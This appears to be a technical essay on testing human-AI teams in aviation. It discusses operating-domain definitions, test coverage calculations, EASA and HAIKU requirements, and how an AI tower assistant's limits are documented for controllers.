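Paragraph 4.1.b(1) of the manual is confusing. Planners must account for conditions that may lead the system to operate outside its expected parameters and quantified bounds, but they must do so by identifying and prioritising test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)", which, read literally, means testing inside those bounds.

The wording makes some sense if the cause of the problem is within the operating domain. One of the manual's examples is data poisoning, which means tampering with the data an AI system uses. Corrupted data can reach the assistant on a clear day with light traffic, so testers could set up those conditions, corrupt the data and observe how the assistant's proposals go wrong. (The other example is hallucination, which is odd because the manual excludes generative AI.) But this reading doesn't help with an emergency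 landing during a snowstorm if the operating domain excludes snow.

Other parts of the manual require tests beyond the bounds. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict the system's behavior after it leaves its expected envelope, and the withheld data must contain out-of-distribution samples. A planner who followed only paragraph 4.1.b(1) could produce a plan with no such cases. Planners therefore need to read these provisions together, and it would help if the department rewrote the paragraph.

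### Who decides how much testing is enough

The manual's procedures set no pass mark and no minimum number of operators. Each test agency defines its own criteria for an adequate test. The manual gives two examples of such criteria: how much the test data differ from the training data, and how well the combinations of features in a dataset match the real operating environment. It gives no example for people, such as how many controllers should take part or for how many hours. The model's required performance comes from the requirements for each system, and the manual refers to a companion volume, DoDM 5000.100, for general measures.

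A good argument for this flexibility is that the manual covers everything from missile defence to decision aids, and a number of operators that suits one system could be unsuitable for another. The scope of testing therefore depends on an assessment of the risks. But one agency could then test the tower assistant with six controllers and another with sixty, and both could comply. If a problem affects one controller in ten, the smaller trial has a 47% chance of revealing it and the larger one a 99.8% chance. The department could keep the flexibility and still require each agency to report this probability, which is easy to calculate.

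A weapon's test plan must also satisfy DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), where it applies. The directive is one source of the manual's authority. The tower assistant is not a weapon, so its testers would probably not need the directive.

The US Department of Defense also published two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems. Under the manual, operational testers use all relevant data from developmental tests, so the quality of those tests also affects operational testing. The office behind the AI guidebook acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the necessary methods and tools are still emerging. This may be another reason the manual contains so few numbers.

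### EASA's levels of autonomy

EASA classifies AI applications on a six-level scale, based on how much they do and how far a person can overrule them. The examples below come from the HAIKU project, which placed its prototypes on the scale.

| Level | What the AI system does | HAIKU example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments what a person can do | Decision support at an airport (1A/1B) |
| 1B | Helps a person make decisions and choose actions | The same airport tool |
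| 2A | Cooperates, with a fixed division of tasks | Tower sequencing assistant |
| 2B | Collaborates towards a shared goal and can change the division of tasks | Diversion adviser for pilots (2A/2B) |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Early concept for urban air traffic |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | None |

The step from 2A to 2B is especially important for trial design. A 2A system helps the user achieve her own goal, follows a task allocation the designers fixed in advance, and gives feedback on what it does. At this level, EASA doesn't assume that the user and the system share an understanding of the situation. At 2B, they do share one, and they adjust strategy and tasks as they go, which makes communication essential. Testers of a 2A system can list in advance who should do what in each scenario. The allocation can change during a 2B trial,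 so testers also have to look for tasks that each side has left to the other.

The levels are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. EUROCONTROL puts the tower assistant at 2A because it gives advice, but to a controller with only a short time to veto a change, it can feel much like 3A, where the system acts and a person may intervene. The lower level may be defensible because the assistant handles a single, fixed task and the controller remains in charge of the runway. But a test plan based on the label alone could miss the hazard of silent consent, which depends on how long the controller has to veto a change.

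Developers are unsure how much human-AI teaming they need. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues held a 25-minute workshop with 20 people from JARVIS, a European project building digital assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. One of the main questions from the workshop was whether the work requires a human-AI team or whether the AI could just be a tool. The researchers conclude that current levels of automation are insufficient for effective teaming. Because the workshop was short and limited to one project, it is better evidence of developers' concerns than of what the technology can do.

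### The European proposal

EASA published its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's announcement, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The consultation was due to close in February 2026. *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, an article from the trade publisher Halldale, says the group that helped develop the proposal included Amazon, Boeing, Thales, the simulator maker CAE and the FAA. The FAA's involvement is surprising because it objects to describing AI as a teammate, and the notice calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming".

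The notice covers Levels 1 and 2, and according to Unmanned Airspace, its subjects include AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In EASA's framework, human factors form a building block separate from AI assurance, so a developer who has shown that a model performs well must still address how people use it. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology and mentions transparency, human oversight and safety throughout the system's life. Such requirements can apply to many kinds of model, but an applicant must turn them into specific scenarios and measures before anyone can run a trial.

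EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rules on the second issue of the agency's Concept Paper. That issue separates cooperation from collaboration, so the distinction is likely to carry over into the rules. Under the terms of reference, EASA first writes a general framework and generic guidance on how to comply with it, then adapts the rules for each branch of aviation.

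The later stage matters for the tower because EASA intends to amend the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences, among many others. The cockpit guidance doesn't cover crew training, but the tower could avoid that gap if the new licensing rules required controllers to learn how the assistant fails. Such a rule could appear in the second notice, planned for 2026. Until EASA adopts final text, a developer can use the proposal to prepare but can't be certain what the agency will require.

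EASA (2026) has proposed a third issue of its Concept Paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems. The new issue adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's manual leaves out. In Level 3 operations, the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all. A whole-team test has to include anyone who can still influence the result, such as a remote supervisor who gets an alert after an hour of doing something else. If there is no such person, testing the team with its operator makes no sense, and the safety case has to rest on the system and on the people who decided where to use it.

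### HAIKU's 165 requirements

The HAIKU project aimed to support design teams, and its requirements cover more than a regulator's usually do. EUROCONTROL's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* groups them into eight areas, drawing on 70 years of human factors research, existing European guidance and the AI Act.

| Area | Requirements | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
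| Human-centred design | 5 | Whether users take part in identifying hazards |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Whether a person has enough information to take over if the AI unexpectedly hands back control |
| Sense-making | 44 | Whether a person can see which data the AI ignored |
| Communication | 21 | Whether users know the limits of the AI's language abilities |
| Teamworking | 11 | Whether enough skilled people are present to recover if the AI fails |
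| Errors and failure management | 13 | Whether logs are available after a failure |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and training needs |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, user acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

The paper gives a total of 165, but its category figures add up to 167. About three in ten of the HAIKU requirements (51) also appear in EASA's guidance. Most of the rest cover areas EASA was not focusing on at the time, including roles and responsibilities, human agency, competencies and organisational readiness. A control tower could therefore meet every human factors requirement in EASA's guidance without anyone checking whether it has enough controllers on shift to run the runway manually when the assistant fails.

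Each requirement is written as a question. The design team answers yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, and gives a justification. Four of the questions on errors deal directly with a system's limits.

One question is whether the AI is robust against edge cases, corner cases, data bias and data poisoning. The question is reasonable, but no design team can honestly answer with an unqualified yes, because the team would have to know every edge case. The justification is the useful part of the answer, because there the team can list the cases it tried and explain how it chose them.

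Another question is whether operators have been trained on the AI's error modes and on how to verify its results, and a related one is whether they have seen examples of wrong advice in simulator training. Such examples go further than a handbook warning, because a controller who has watched the assistant propose a plausible but wrong order during snow clearance knows what that error looks like on her screen. However, the training can cover only errors already found, and the requirement doesn't specify how many examples she should see or how often.

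The fourth question is whether operators have enough "unfiltered" displays, which show critical information that has not passed through the AI. Suppose a faulty speed reading leads the assistant to put an aircraft in the wrong place in the arrival order. If the controller's only view of the traffic comes from the assistant, that order will look consistent with everything else on her screen. A separate radar display gives her a chance to see that the aircraft is further away than the assistant calculated. This works only if the display does not depend on the same faulty reading, so designers need to trace where its data come from.

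The largest area, sense-making, includes 13 requirements on explaining the AI's output. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues cite two experiments in which giving operators more information did not necessarily lead to better outcomes. The lowest level of information covered what the system was doing, the next added its reasoning, and the highest added its projections and their uncertainty. The tower assistant gives a single line of explanation, which the project considers sufficient because controllers have little time to accept or reject a change.

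### What happened in the trials

HAIKU applied the requirements to its prototypes between December 2023 and January 2025, typically in a full-day session with each design team. Separately, it tested the prototypes with pilots and controllers in simulators, which produced a different kind of evidence.

A prototype called FOCUS helps a pilot flying alone who is startled by a sudden event such as a lightning strike. It detects the reaction from signals such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It then compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires attention, and highlights the right instrument. Five pilots tested it in the first trial and 12 in the second, both in a stationary Airbus A320 simulator. According to the paper's summary of the results, FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly, although the project team was still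 analysing changes tested in the second trial.

Another 12 pilots tested COMBI, which recommends up to three airports when a crew can't land at its destination or its planned alternative. COMBI takes less than a minute, while a crew can need 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport. An unspecified number of controllers tested the sequencing assistant in simulations in Madrid.

The day-long review of FOCUS with its designers raised 27 issues for possible changes or further tests. The resulting improvements included a clearer display of whether the support was on or off, spoken directions and measures of workload. The team also considered whether FOCUS could interfere with other alerts during an emergency, the kind of interaction that Boeing's simulator tests had missed. This suggests that a checklist can reveal problems that a trial with one scenario might not. The review is weaker evidence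 that these 165 requirements are the right ones, because nobody compared them with a shorter list or with a review by the same experts without a list.

The project's answers about errors show why self-assessment needs an outside check. The design teams said that people could detect the AI's errors and intervene. They reasoned that pilots noticed when something was incorrect, which was usually due to a mistake in the system's database. But to measure how well pilots detected errors, testers would also have to count the errors that nobody noticed.

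According to the same answer, no edge cases had arisen so far, which was to be expected with so few participants. If an edge case occurs in one FOCUS session in a hundred, and each of the 17 pilots flew one session, the chance of never seeing it would be 0.99¹⁷, or 84%. For most edge cases, the chance of being missed was probably higher, because both trials used the same lightning-strike scenario. A case that arises only with, say, a failed electrical system could not have occurred.

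Another question covered both whether people trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether they learn to recognise its malfunctions and bad judgement. The recorded answer is yes, but the justification contradicts the second part. Users did not over-trust the systems, because they knew these were prototypes, but nobody had taught them to recognise abnormal behaviour. Asking about the two parts separately would have been better, because the single yes hides the absence of this safeguard.

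The lack of training is understandable, because the project works through its training requirements mainly once a design is stable, and these prototypes had not reached that point. But it limits what the trials can show. Because the systems were new, the people HAIKU tested were more suspicious than future users are likely to be. They were also less prepared than future users should be. These differences have opposite effects, and the trials provide no way to tell which effect is larger.

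According to EUROCONTROL's paper, analysts who look for hazards lack a good model of how a particular AI system can fail in a particular setting, and they know even less about how people and AI fail together. The term "complacency" describes one such failure but doesn't predict when it will occur. The paper raises the question of how anyone can certify a safety-critical system if its users are likely to become complacent and the AI can fail. It suggests simulations that last months, so researchers can observe habits as they form.

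Controllers would also be less likely to suspect planted errors in a months-long trial. Suppose six controllers each work 60 simulated shifts, and testers plant a wrong sequence in one shift out of twenty. Each controller would see only three wrong sequences, weeks apart, among otherwise good advice. The trial would take 360 controller shifts and give testers 18 chances to see whether controllers accept a wrong proposal, enough to estimate the acceptance rate to within about 20 percentage points.

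## Defining the operating domain and covering it with test cases

The HAIKU teams couldn't honestly claim that their systems were robust against edge cases, because nothing limited which cases the claim had to cover. Engineers deal with this problem by specifying the conditions in which people may use the system, then showing that their tests cover those conditions. An outsider can check this narrower claim, and operators can see which conditions the evidence covers.

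The car industry has developed this approach furthest, so most of the standards here are about automated driving. They apply fairly well to the control tower, except in their treatment of people.

### Writing down the conditions

ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, gives two examples of operating domains. A slow shuttle's domain might consist of fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system's might be a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. It is unclear whether "dry" includes a road that is still damp an hour after rain. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) so that developers, buyers and regulators could describe such conditions in the same terms. The standard sorts conditions into three groups, which also suit a tower if the details are changed.

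| Group in ISO 34503 | Examples for a car | Possible equivalents for the tower assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements (things that stay in place) | Lanes, junctions, road surface, temporary structures | Runway, taxiways, closures |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, light, connectivity | The same, plus visibility and the quality of radar data |
| Dynamic elements (things that move) | Other road users, the vehicle itself | Number and type of aircraft, vehicles on the runway |

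The format allows inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, and boundaries should be objective. A hypothetical domain for the assistant might include one runway and visibility of at least 1,000 metres, exclude snowfall, and allow forty movements an hour in daylight but only twenty-five at night. "Heavy traffic" wouldn't work as a boundary because two controllers could disagree about whether it had started. Forty movements an hour is also ambiguous unless the developer states whether it means the past hour or the next one.

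EASA's Concept Paper uses a similar definition at two levels. The *operational domain* is the set of conditions in which the whole system should work, and the *operational design domain* is the set for the machine-learning component inside it. Developers have to trace one to the other because the component may never receive a condition in the form people would name. Snow might reach the assistant's neural network only as a series of aircraft that take longer than usual to leave the runway. If a developer wrote "no snow" for the system but set no limit on runway occupancy times for the network, the two domains would not match.

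ISO 34503 also distinguishes the conditions a system was designed for from those it will meet in use. The *target operational domain* describes the place of deployment, such as a particular airport, including its winter weather. If it is larger than the design domain, someone has to handle the conditions the design leaves out, and ISO acknowledges that no practical definition will cover every attribute or event at the site. If the airport's assistant was not designed for snow, for example, the controller would have to sequence aircraft herself whenever it snows. A buyer can judge whether that is acceptable only after comparing the two domains. If it snows on 60 days a year, the airport may decide that it needs a different assistant.

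### Noticing that the system has left its domain

A written boundary protects people only if somebody or something notices when the system crosses it. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* states that a developer can confine the safety argument to the domain only if the vehicle has strategies for staying inside it. ISO 34503 calls for a fallback manoeuvre when a vehicle leaves its domain, but doesn't cover how to monitor the conditions that define the domain. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes an automated driving system as one that recognises the limits of its domain without help. Recognising a limit is one reason some cars ask their drivers to take over.

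In the tower, the controller and the assistant could divide the work of monitoring the domain's boundaries. The assistant can read the visibility sensor and count movements. It may have no data on snow ploughs, in which case the controller has to know that ploughing is outside the domain and switch the assistant off. Each boundary therefore needs a numerical limit and must be assigned to either the controller or the assistant. Testers need to check that whichever is responsible detects an exit from the domain in time.

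In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) work through a hypothetical landing-sequence adviser much like the HAIKU prototype. They suggest a warning when the system nears the edge of its domain, though they admit that the edge can be hard to detect. They also suggest a safety margin. If the tower expects to use the assistant down to 1,000 metres of visibility, the developer could design and test it down to 800, so that a sensor error of 100 metres wouldn't take it outside the tested range. A margin is much harder to define for "type of aircraft" than for visibility, because the next type outside the domain may be as different as a helicopter.

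Tests also need to cover conditions outside the operating domain. ISO 34503 treats this as important because people may use a system in situations it wasn't designed for. If the assistant should not start when visibility is 700 metres, testers have to reproduce that visibility and try to start it.

### Known and unknown hazards

A system can still handle some conditions in its domain badly when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this danger. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises the standard's subject as the safety of the intended function under performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. For example, a camera has a performance limitation if it works as specified but can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

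The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Applied to the tower, that gives four boxes.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Rain at a quiet hour, which the assistant handles well | Snow clearance, when half its proposals are wrong |
| **Unknown** | An untested aircraft type that turns out to cause no trouble | A fault or coincidence that nobody has thought of |

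The developer tries to shrink both hazardous boxes until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazard, the developer finds the *triggering condition*, the feature of the scenario that sets off the bad behaviour, then changes the design or restricts the domain and tests whether the remedy works. The developer must search for unknown hazards, for instance through long trials on real roads or randomly varied simulations. Any hazard found moves into the known box, where the developer can treat it.

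The scheme is good for organising work, but developers can't count the hazards in its most important category, the unknown ones. They can report how many known hazards are left, but they have to estimate the number of unknown ones from how often their search still turns up something new.

Foreseeable misuse is the part of ISO 21448 most relevant to human-AI teams. The standard covers people who use a system in a way the maker didn't intend, including through overconfidence, but not people who deliberately tamper with it. Direct misuse can trigger the hazard, as when a controller leaves the assistant running during snow clearance. Indirect misuse makes errors harder to contain but doesn't cause them, as when a controller lets every change take effect without looking and so no longer catches the assistant's mistakes.

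This analysis therefore clearly covers over-reliance, whereas the FDA's definition of a use error leaves it unclear whether over-reliance counts. "Misuse" is a harsh word for it, though, because the design encourages people to accept proposals without checking them when silence counts as consent and most proposals are right. Under the standard's logic, the developer can respond by changing the design.

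ISO 34502, the framework for testing driving systems with scenarios, leaves out misuse and the human-machine interface, according to the scope statement in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. A developer who followed only that framework could build a large library of traffic scenarios without including one in which the driver has misunderstood the system.

### What UL 4600 and the UN rules demand

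Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) includes a definition from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which an edge case occurs only occasionally but still needs specific attention in the design. It will come up often enough across a full fleet to be a problem, though the designers may not have thought of it. Suppose a particular confusing pattern of arrivals occurs once in 100,000 sequences. It will occur about once a year at a tower that handles 300 sequences a day, and about 200 times a year across 200 such towers. A test with 1,000 sequences has a 1% chance of including it.

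Koopman was the main author of UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products that work without a human supervisor. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in its domain. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) names UL 4600 and ISO 21448 as the well-known standards for defining and measuring test coverage. UL 4600 contains long lists of prompts about hazards and conditions, and the developer has to address the mandatory ones or explain why they don't apply. It doesn't set a required list of road tests or a pass mark. The developer must also collect data after deployment that could show the argument to be wrong, so a surprise on the road counts as evidence against the safety case even if nobody was hurt.

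The new UN rules are similar in this respect. UN News (2026) reported in June that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, prove that their test environments are credible, demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it in use. The rules exist as two parallel texts, one of which is now UN Regulation No. 185. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

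The UN therefore doesn't give manufacturers a list of edge cases to pass. The assessor runs confirmatory tests. Under a proposed explanation of the clause on these tests, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor could choose tests inside the domain, at its boundary or beyond it. The choice depends on the feature, its domain and the claims in the manufacturer's safety case.

This has the same advantage as the Pentagon's withheld test data. But an assessor who starts from the manufacturer's claims may also miss what the manufacturer missed. The first versions of the UN texts don't include a standard taxonomy for describing the domain, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as left for later work. Until regulators add one, manufacturers can describe the same road in different terms, which makes it harder for an assessor to see that one has left something out.

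### Counting combinations

Once the conditions have names and values, testers can measure how much of the domain their tests cover. ISO 34503 requires a comparison between the test scenarios and the domain definition, but testers still need a measure of coverage, which *combinatorial testing* provides.

Suppose the assistant's domain has eight conditions: visibility, wind, precipitation, runway surface, daylight, traffic level, mix of aircraft sizes, and quality of radar data. Each has three values, such as good, reduced and poor visibility. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, which is too many to run with controllers in a simulator. But many failures need only two conditions to coincide, such as poor visibility with an icy runway. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each pair of conditions has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so the number of value pairs is

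28 × 9 = 252.

If 189 of the 252 pairs occur in the test data, *pair coverage* is 189 / 252 = 75%. The developer has to test each of the other 63 pairs or exclude it from the domain.

A full set needs few tests because each test covers 28 pairs at once. Covering all 252 pairs takes at least nine tests, but nine would be enough only if no pair were repeated, which is impossible with eight conditions. A simple construction needs 15. It numbers the values of every condition from 1 to 3 and starts with nine tests chosen to cover all the pairs among the first four conditions. In those nine tests, the fifth condition copies the first, the sixth copies the second, and so on. This covers everything except the cases in which a condition and its copy have different values. Six more tests cover those cases, one for each way of giving the first four conditions one value and the last four another. Mathematicians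 have found sets of only 13 tests.

Some missing pairs can't occur, such as heavy rain on a dry runway. If 12 of the 63 are impossible, the calculation should exclude them, which raises coverage to 189 / 240, or about 79%. UN regulators have faced the same issue. The draft guidance on safety cases already mentioned links between a domain's parameters, and the engineering group WMG proposed wording that extends this to links between the parameters' values, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

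That leaves 51 pairs to test or exclude. Excluding them one by one would be useless in a tower, because no controller can remember 51 forbidden combinations. Excluding a whole value is easier to follow. The rule "Do not use on an icy runway" removes 21 pairs at once, but it also rules out the assistant in some conditions where it might have worked.

Full pair coverage is a low standard for two reasons. The first is that some failures occur only when three conditions combine. Eight conditions with three values each have 1,512 triples, and 15 tests can cover at most 840 of them, or 56%. The corner case described earlier, an emergency landing in fog with a taxiway closed, is a triple, and a test set that covers every pair could easily miss it.

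One test per pair is also weak evidence about a neural network, which may get one foggy evening right and the next one wrong. If it fails in 5% of the cases with a certain pair, testers need 59 varied cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Running the 15-test set 59 times, with different traffic each time, takes 885 tests. Running that many is practical for software alone but not with controllers, so a sensible plan would run all 885 without people and then show controllers the cases the software got wrong.

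Testers should count only the tests they ran as planned. A session planned for poor visibility may have had reduced visibility instead because someone set the simulator wrongly. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) includes guidance on comparing the specified test cases with the executed ones. Testers should use software to count pairs in a large dataset. The Pentagon's operational test office has sponsored work on one such tool, the Coverage of Data Explorer, which is among the projects in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024).

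### Measuring the distance between test data and field data

A test set can contain every pair and still poorly represent conditions at the airport, because coverage ignores how often each condition occurs. Measures of the distance between datasets account for this frequency. The Pentagon manual also gives the difference between two datasets as one example of a criterion for an adequate test.

The simplest kind compares shares. Suppose 80% of the test cases have clear weather, 15% have rain and 5% have snow, while the figures for January at the airport are 50%, 20% and 30%. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences:

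½ × (30 + 5 + 25) = 30 percentage points.

Testers would have to change the weather in 30% of the test cases to match January. If the assistant's error rate is 3% in clear weather, 5% in rain and 30% in snow, its average error rate in the test is 4.65%, but it will make errors in 11.5% of cases in January. Testers can correct the average by giving the snow cases more weight, if they have enough of them to know that the 30% error rate in snow is about right.

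Another measure is the share of pairs occurring in the field that are missing from the test data. If a month of real traffic contains 200 of the 252 pairs, and 20 of those are absent from the tests, the gap is 10%. This is often more useful than overall coverage because it leaves out pairs that never occur at the airport.

For measurements on a continuous scale, testers can calculate how far a single new case lies from the data they already have. Checking each measurement against its own range isn't enough. Heavy aircraft usually approach faster than light ones, so an aircraft that is both heavy and slow is odd even if its weight and its speed are each within the normal range. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account. For two measurements, write *z*₁ and *z*₂ for how many standard deviations each lies from its average, and ρ for the correlation between them. Then

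*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

If weight and speed have a correlation of 0.9, an aircraft two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2.1, while one that is two above in weight and two below in speed has a distance of about 8.9. Testers who sort field cases by distance can inspect the most unusual ones first.

Distance alone doesn't prove whether the system will work or fail. An irrelevant difference, such as a new colour scheme in a camera image, can make a familiar case look far away. A dangerous case can look close if the measurements leave out whatever makes it dangerous. Distance is most useful for deciding where to test next, or when field data have changed enough to justify new tests.

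### Conditions that nobody listed

Coverage and distance share a weakness because both depend on what testers choose to measure. The eight conditions in the example don't include snow ploughs, so the developer could raise pair coverage to 100% with tests in snow, on icy runways and in heavy traffic without ever including a plough. The report would be accurate, but half the assistant's proposals during snow clearance would still be wrong. A high percentage may even do harm if managers think "100% coverage" means that the tests cover all conditions at the airport rather than only those on the list.

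A longer list of conditions isn't always better. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* points out that nobody can specify every scenario on a public road, so the description has to be a compromise, simple enough to cover with tests but detailed enough to keep the characteristics that create hazards. A list of conditions also leaves out the sequence and timing of events, which many accidents depend on. ISO 34503 accounts for this by separating the domain from the scenario, which adds events, triggers and the behaviour of everyone involved. Two tests with identical weather and traffic can be very different if in one of them an aircraft declares an emergency ten seconds after the assistant has changed the order.

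Engineers reply that they can add conditions as they learn about them. Incidents are one source of new conditions. Larwood and colleagues base their example on a case from December 2023, in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and the controller missed an opportunity to land it earlier. An airport that had never listed "declared emergency" as a condition would have good reason to add it. If each condition has three values, adding a ninth condition creates 8 × 9 = 72 new pairs and brings the total to 324. Coverage then falls from 75% to 58% if the existing data contain none of the new pairs. The lower figure is better because it takes into account pairs that were missing from the data even before the condition was listed.

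Hazard analysis can find conditions before an incident reveals them. Larwood and colleagues diagram who does what, mark every point at which information passes between the controller and the AI, and ask a fixed set of questions at each point, including how much the output changes if the input changes slightly and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the domain. They then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In their example, a recommendation that the controller can't understand has two possible causes: data at the edge of the domain, and a sequence that keeps changing in response to tiny changes in the input. The second cause suggests a condition that would not appear in a list of weather and traffic conditions, which is how close the best two sequences are to a tie. When they are nearly tied, a one-knot change in an aircraft's speed could reverse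 the order on the controller's screen.

The method works well for hazards that a careful analyst can imagine and incidents that have already happened somewhere, but it is disputed whether something important always remains outside both. Developers should therefore publish the list of conditions alongside the percentage, with the source of each condition. An assessor can then see that ploughs are missing and ask why, which the percentage alone would not prompt them to do.

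### The controller's condition

In the fuel emergency, investigators found that the controller "was faced with a complex and high workload scenario". Workload, fatigue and experience affect a team's result as much as fog does, yet many domain specifications leave them out. The three groups in ISO 34503 cover the surroundings, the traffic and the vehicle. Conditions inside the vehicle, which would include the driver's state, appear in an informative annex, which means compliance doesn't require following it.

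This is because the standard is mainly for cars that do all the driving within their domain, some of them with nobody ready to take over, so the driver's state often matters less than the weather. The UN rules deal with the driver separately. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which the US road safety agency asked for views on the draft global regulation, lists the safety of interactions between the user and the driving system as one of its parts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the parallel UN Regulation has a clause on whether a person is looking at the area relevant to driving. But putting people in a separate chapter makes it easy to test them separately too, which is a problem for a control tower, where the controller is working the whole time the assistant is on.

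*Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) lists human behaviour, the environment and the AI's blind spots as three sources of uncertainty in an AI system. One of its proposed requirements is a map of the limits of both human and AI competence. It leaves open how to develop test cases that identify edge and corner cases, particularly where people are operating the system.

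An invented example shows why the two maps need to be combined. In light traffic, the assistant is wrong in 5% of cases and the controller accepts 60% of its wrong proposals, so 3% of all sequences are bad ones that she let through. In heavy traffic, the assistant is wrong in 10% of cases and the controller, now too busy to check, accepts 95% of its wrong proposals, so the figure rises to 9.5%. The assistant's error rate doubles, but the rate of bad sequences reaching the runway more than triples. A developer who tested the assistant in heavy traffic and the controller in light traffic would predict 6%.

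A specification can include operator variables like any other condition, as long as they have objective boundaries. For an air traffic controller, hours on shift, taken from the roster, can stand in for fatigue, which no tower instrument measures. The number of aircraft she is handling can stand in for workload, and her hours working with the assistant for experience. These are rough substitutes, since a controller with four aircraft and one emergency may be busier than one with ten routine arrivals.

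Adding the three conditions to the original eight, with three values each, raises the number of pairs from 252 to 495. If the test data come from recorded traffic with no controllers, none of the new pairs is covered, and coverage drops from 75% to 38%. A full pairwise set for eleven conditions still needs only 15 tests. However, each test now requires a real controller with the right experience at the right point in a shift, and one controller per test isn't enough to separate the effect of fatigue from that controller's habits. Repeating the set with ten different groups of controllers would take 150 sessions, a large but feasible trial.

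Testers then have to decide which of these conditions should limit the use of the assistant. High workload belongs inside the domain because the airport bought the assistant for busy periods, so the developer has to show that the team copes with it. Experience is easier to restrict. The airport could bar controllers with fewer than 20 hours on the assistant from using it alone at night, and the supervisor can enforce that rule through the roster, without asking a tired controller to judge her own fatigue.

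## Documenting a system's limits for its operators

A supervisor can use the roster to keep an inexperienced controller from working alone with the assistant at night. With most other limits, the controller herself has to notice when the assistant has reached one, so someone has to tell her what they are.

Disclosure matters because operators can compensate only for weaknesses they know about. In the example at the start, the team's errors fell from 59 to about 36 without any change to the model, once the controller knew to sequence by hand during snow clearance.

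The benefit depends on how specific the warning is. Suppose the handbook's only warning is that the assistant "may be less accurate in poor conditions". The controller takes this to mean fog and sequences 60 foggy cases by hand, although the assistant is no worse in fog than usual. The total stays at about 59 because, despite following the warning, she still accepts the bad proposals during snow clearance.

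A developer can also disclose a newly found weakness the same day, while fixing the model may take months, but the operator then has to avoid the error herself. A supplier also has a reason to warn about everything, because an extra warning takes almost no effort and may help it in a lawsuit. The operator then has to find the two warnings that matter among forty.

### MAP 2.2 and the NIST playbook

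NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, consists mostly of outcomes for organisations to aim at. The outcome on limits is MAP 2.2, in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). To achieve it, an organisation documents the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output, with enough information for "relevant AI actors" to make decisions and act on them. These actors can include developers, buyers and operators, who need very different information, and MAP 2.2 doesn't specify how much is enough for each.

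A companion playbook suggests ways to achieve the outcomes. For MAP 2.2, NIST's *Map* lists six actions. One is to document the settings and conditions outside the system's intended use, which for the tower assistant would include snow clearance. Another is to document what the system depends on, such as data from other systems. If the assistant relies on a radar feed and the supplier changes the radar's software, the assistant's limits may change even if the assistant itself hasn't. *Map* also suggests recording potentially harmful connections to outside networks, financial markets and critical infrastructure.

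The other actions involve the system's users. Designers work with them on how the system fits their workflow and explains its output. The organisation tests people and AI together under conditions close to real use, and collects feedback on whether the system achieved its purpose and whether users correctly understand its output. Under the playbook, designers define the knowledge limits and then confirm and refine them through testing, which means a test can prove a stated limit wrong.

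MAP 3.4 covers operators' proficiency, and its suggested actions include training on known limitations and certifying operators to use the system in defined contexts, with information about what lies outside them. In the same part of the playbook, NIST cautions that doctors who use an AI system bring medical knowledge and probably don't need to know machine learning. It sees the challenge as using their expertise rather than educating them about the system's capabilities. Training on limits is compatible with this if it uses the operators' own terms. "Do not use while ploughs are on the runway" makes sense to any controller, while "performance degrades when runway occupancy times shift from the training distribution" doesn't, though both describe the same weakness.

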